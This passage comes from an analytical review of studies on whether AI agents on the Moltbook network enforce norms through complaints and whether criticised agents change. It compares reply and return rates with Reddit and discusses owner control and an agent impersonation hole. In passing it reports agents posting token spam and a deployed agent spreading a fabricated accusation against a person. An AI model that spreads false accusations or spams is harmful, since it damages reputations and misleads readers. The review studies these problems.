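| Complained, as a share of those that discussed it | 70% | 50% |
| Complained, as a share of all | 45% | 27% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents uphold their norms with words, even across community boundaries. With so few communities, the difference between 70% and 50% could be due to chance. The difference in the last row is more convincing, but community size may partly explain it, since larger communities are more likely both to receive protocol posts and to contain at least one complaint.

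Agents that complain about spam in communities without protocol posts may still be victims of it, because it can fill their own feeds. The agent that mentioned JSON blobs, for example, was complaining about its own feed. Many of these complaints may therefore be closer to second-party than to third-party enforcement.

Another weakness is how the labels were checked. Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether groups of posts followed a community's norm, and they checked its answers against the code in the protocol posts. The answers matched almost perfectly, but a "norm" here meant a fixed way of writing posts, so the protocol posts counted as following one. The researchers report no similar check for the complaint labels, which matter more for their conclusion about enforcement.

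All 886 of these texts were also separate posts, not replies to the accounts that had posted the code. They resemble gossip more than reprimands, and the offenders may never have read them.

### Owners behind the accounts

Both studies treat what an account writes as the agent's own behaviour. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and how people ran spam campaigns on the site. So one owner could have told an agent to collect tokens, and another could have told theirs to complain about spam. Feng and colleagues themselves cite research that traces many of Moltbook's viral episodes to people.

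Owners can also decide how an agent responds to criticism. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a test agent on Moltbook whose rules require it to avoid provocative posts and to disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent with these rules is following its instructions when it ignores a complaint.

In Moltbook's first days, a message might not have come from the account named on it, so an agent could hardly earn or lose a reputation. TechRadar recounts that four days after the launch, reporters revealed a security hole that let anyone impersonate any agent. Moltbook then closed the hole and reset the access keys.

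Neither study can therefore show that agents developed these norms among themselves. A complaint can still affect the agents that read it, regardless of who wanted it written.

### Do criticised agents change?

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, later studied what happens after an agent is challenged. They compared five Moltbook communities with five similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021. They used a program to search for replies containing phrases such as "that's wrong" or "source?", then checked whether the challenged author came back. They also had two language models judge whether anyone had answered the challenge with a clarification, a concession or some other serious response.

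| After a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody replied to it | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Serious response, according to GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Serious response, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 1.5% |

Many of the Moltbook challenges were probably not criticism. GPT-5.4 checked a sample and agreed that the reply was a challenge in 22% of cases on Moltbook, compared with 66% on Reddit. In the Moltbook example that Zhang and colleagues print, an agent lists what an earlier comment implies for AI development. The reply reads more like agreement, and the program may have selected it because one item begins with "Stop", which is on the list of challenging words. After correction for such errors, challenges on Reddit are still about 11 times as likely to get a reply as those on Moltbook.

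Zhang and colleagues also looked for lasting effects of being challenged. They compared 234 challenged authors on Moltbook with 234 similar ones that nobody had challenged, measuring how often they hedged and challenged others, and how long their comments were. They found no significant change in any of these measures. This is the most direct evidence available on whether criticism changes agents, but it concerns their style. An agent that stopped posting spam after a complaint could easily look the same on all three measures.

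The same method gives no good evidence that criticism changes people. Reddit users hedged more and wrote longer comments after being challenged. But the researchers found even larger average changes around an earlier date they picked, before anyone had challenged these users, so the users were apparently changing already.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, also found that agents did not adapt their later posts to the votes and comments they received. Feng and colleagues report that agents did change after praise, with 71% writing posts less like their own profile descriptions after their most upvoted post. However, agents in the same collection drifted away from their profiles over time anyway, and the researchers did not compare the praised agents with agents that had received no such praise.

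### Criticism that never reaches the offender

Many agents may never reopen their own threads, so they would not see the criticism or react to it. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with four models, including GPT-5.4. Each model had supposedly made a claim that somebody then challenged, and the researchers varied whether the model could read the challenge. GPT-5.4 used phrases such as "fair point" or "to clarify" in 40.9% of its answers when it could read the challenge and in 7.8% when it could not. A harmless comment of the same length had no such effect (7.3%), so the model was reacting to the disagreement and not just to the extra text.

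A platform could therefore get criticized agents to respond more often by showing them the criticism. But an agent that replies "fair point" may still repeat the criticized behavior in the next thread.

Criticism could help an offender that wants attention. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that negative posts on Moltbook drew many more replies than neutral or positive ones, and that most of these replies were neutral. Posts with more comments also tended to have more upvotes, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to visibility. If comments make a post more visible, a complaint gives the post a wider audience, and ignoring the post would punish the offender more.

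Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instructions during the 40 days they studied. Limits on posting and content filters changed agents' behaviour immediately, whereas advice to stay on topic had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Any later fall in protocol posts would be weak evidence that the complaints had worked, because the platform's changes could also have caused it. A better test would be to send warnings to a random half of the accounts posting spam, make sure that their agents read them, and then compare the two halves.

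### Words and sanctions that carry a price

The writer of a complaint on Moltbook gives up almost nothing, and the target loses nothing. The 305 complaints about mbc-20 therefore show only that some agents, or their owners, disapproved of the scheme, not that anyone would sacrifice something to uphold a standard, as punishers do in the third-party games.

Words that take little effort can still influence behaviour if somebody acts on them, as donors could in Zhu and colleagues' game by refusing to help. Moltbook's agents rarely need anything from each other, so a bad reputation has few consequences. Taking an agent's tokens punishes it whatever readers do, although in the public goods game this drove one o1-mini agent away instead of making it contribute.

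Mistaken criticism also does less damage than mistaken punishment. A complaint on Moltbook harms its target only if readers believe it and act on it, whereas costly punishment harms its target immediately.

That protection is weaker when the accused is a person with a job and a reputation outside the network. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that a deployed agent passed on a fabricated accusation against a person. In Zhu and colleagues' game, honest witnesses outnumbered the two colluding liars, but a person accused by an agent on a site like Moltbook may have no witnesses there and no account to reply from. An accused agent would have an account, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it would seldom return to deny the charge.

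Agents would have more reason to check an accusation before repeating it if they lost something when it proved false. But someone would first have to show that it was false, which is difficult when hardly anyone returns to a dispute. Agents on Moltbook also almost never downvote comments, so an agent that spreads a false accusation there is unlikely to lose even karma.
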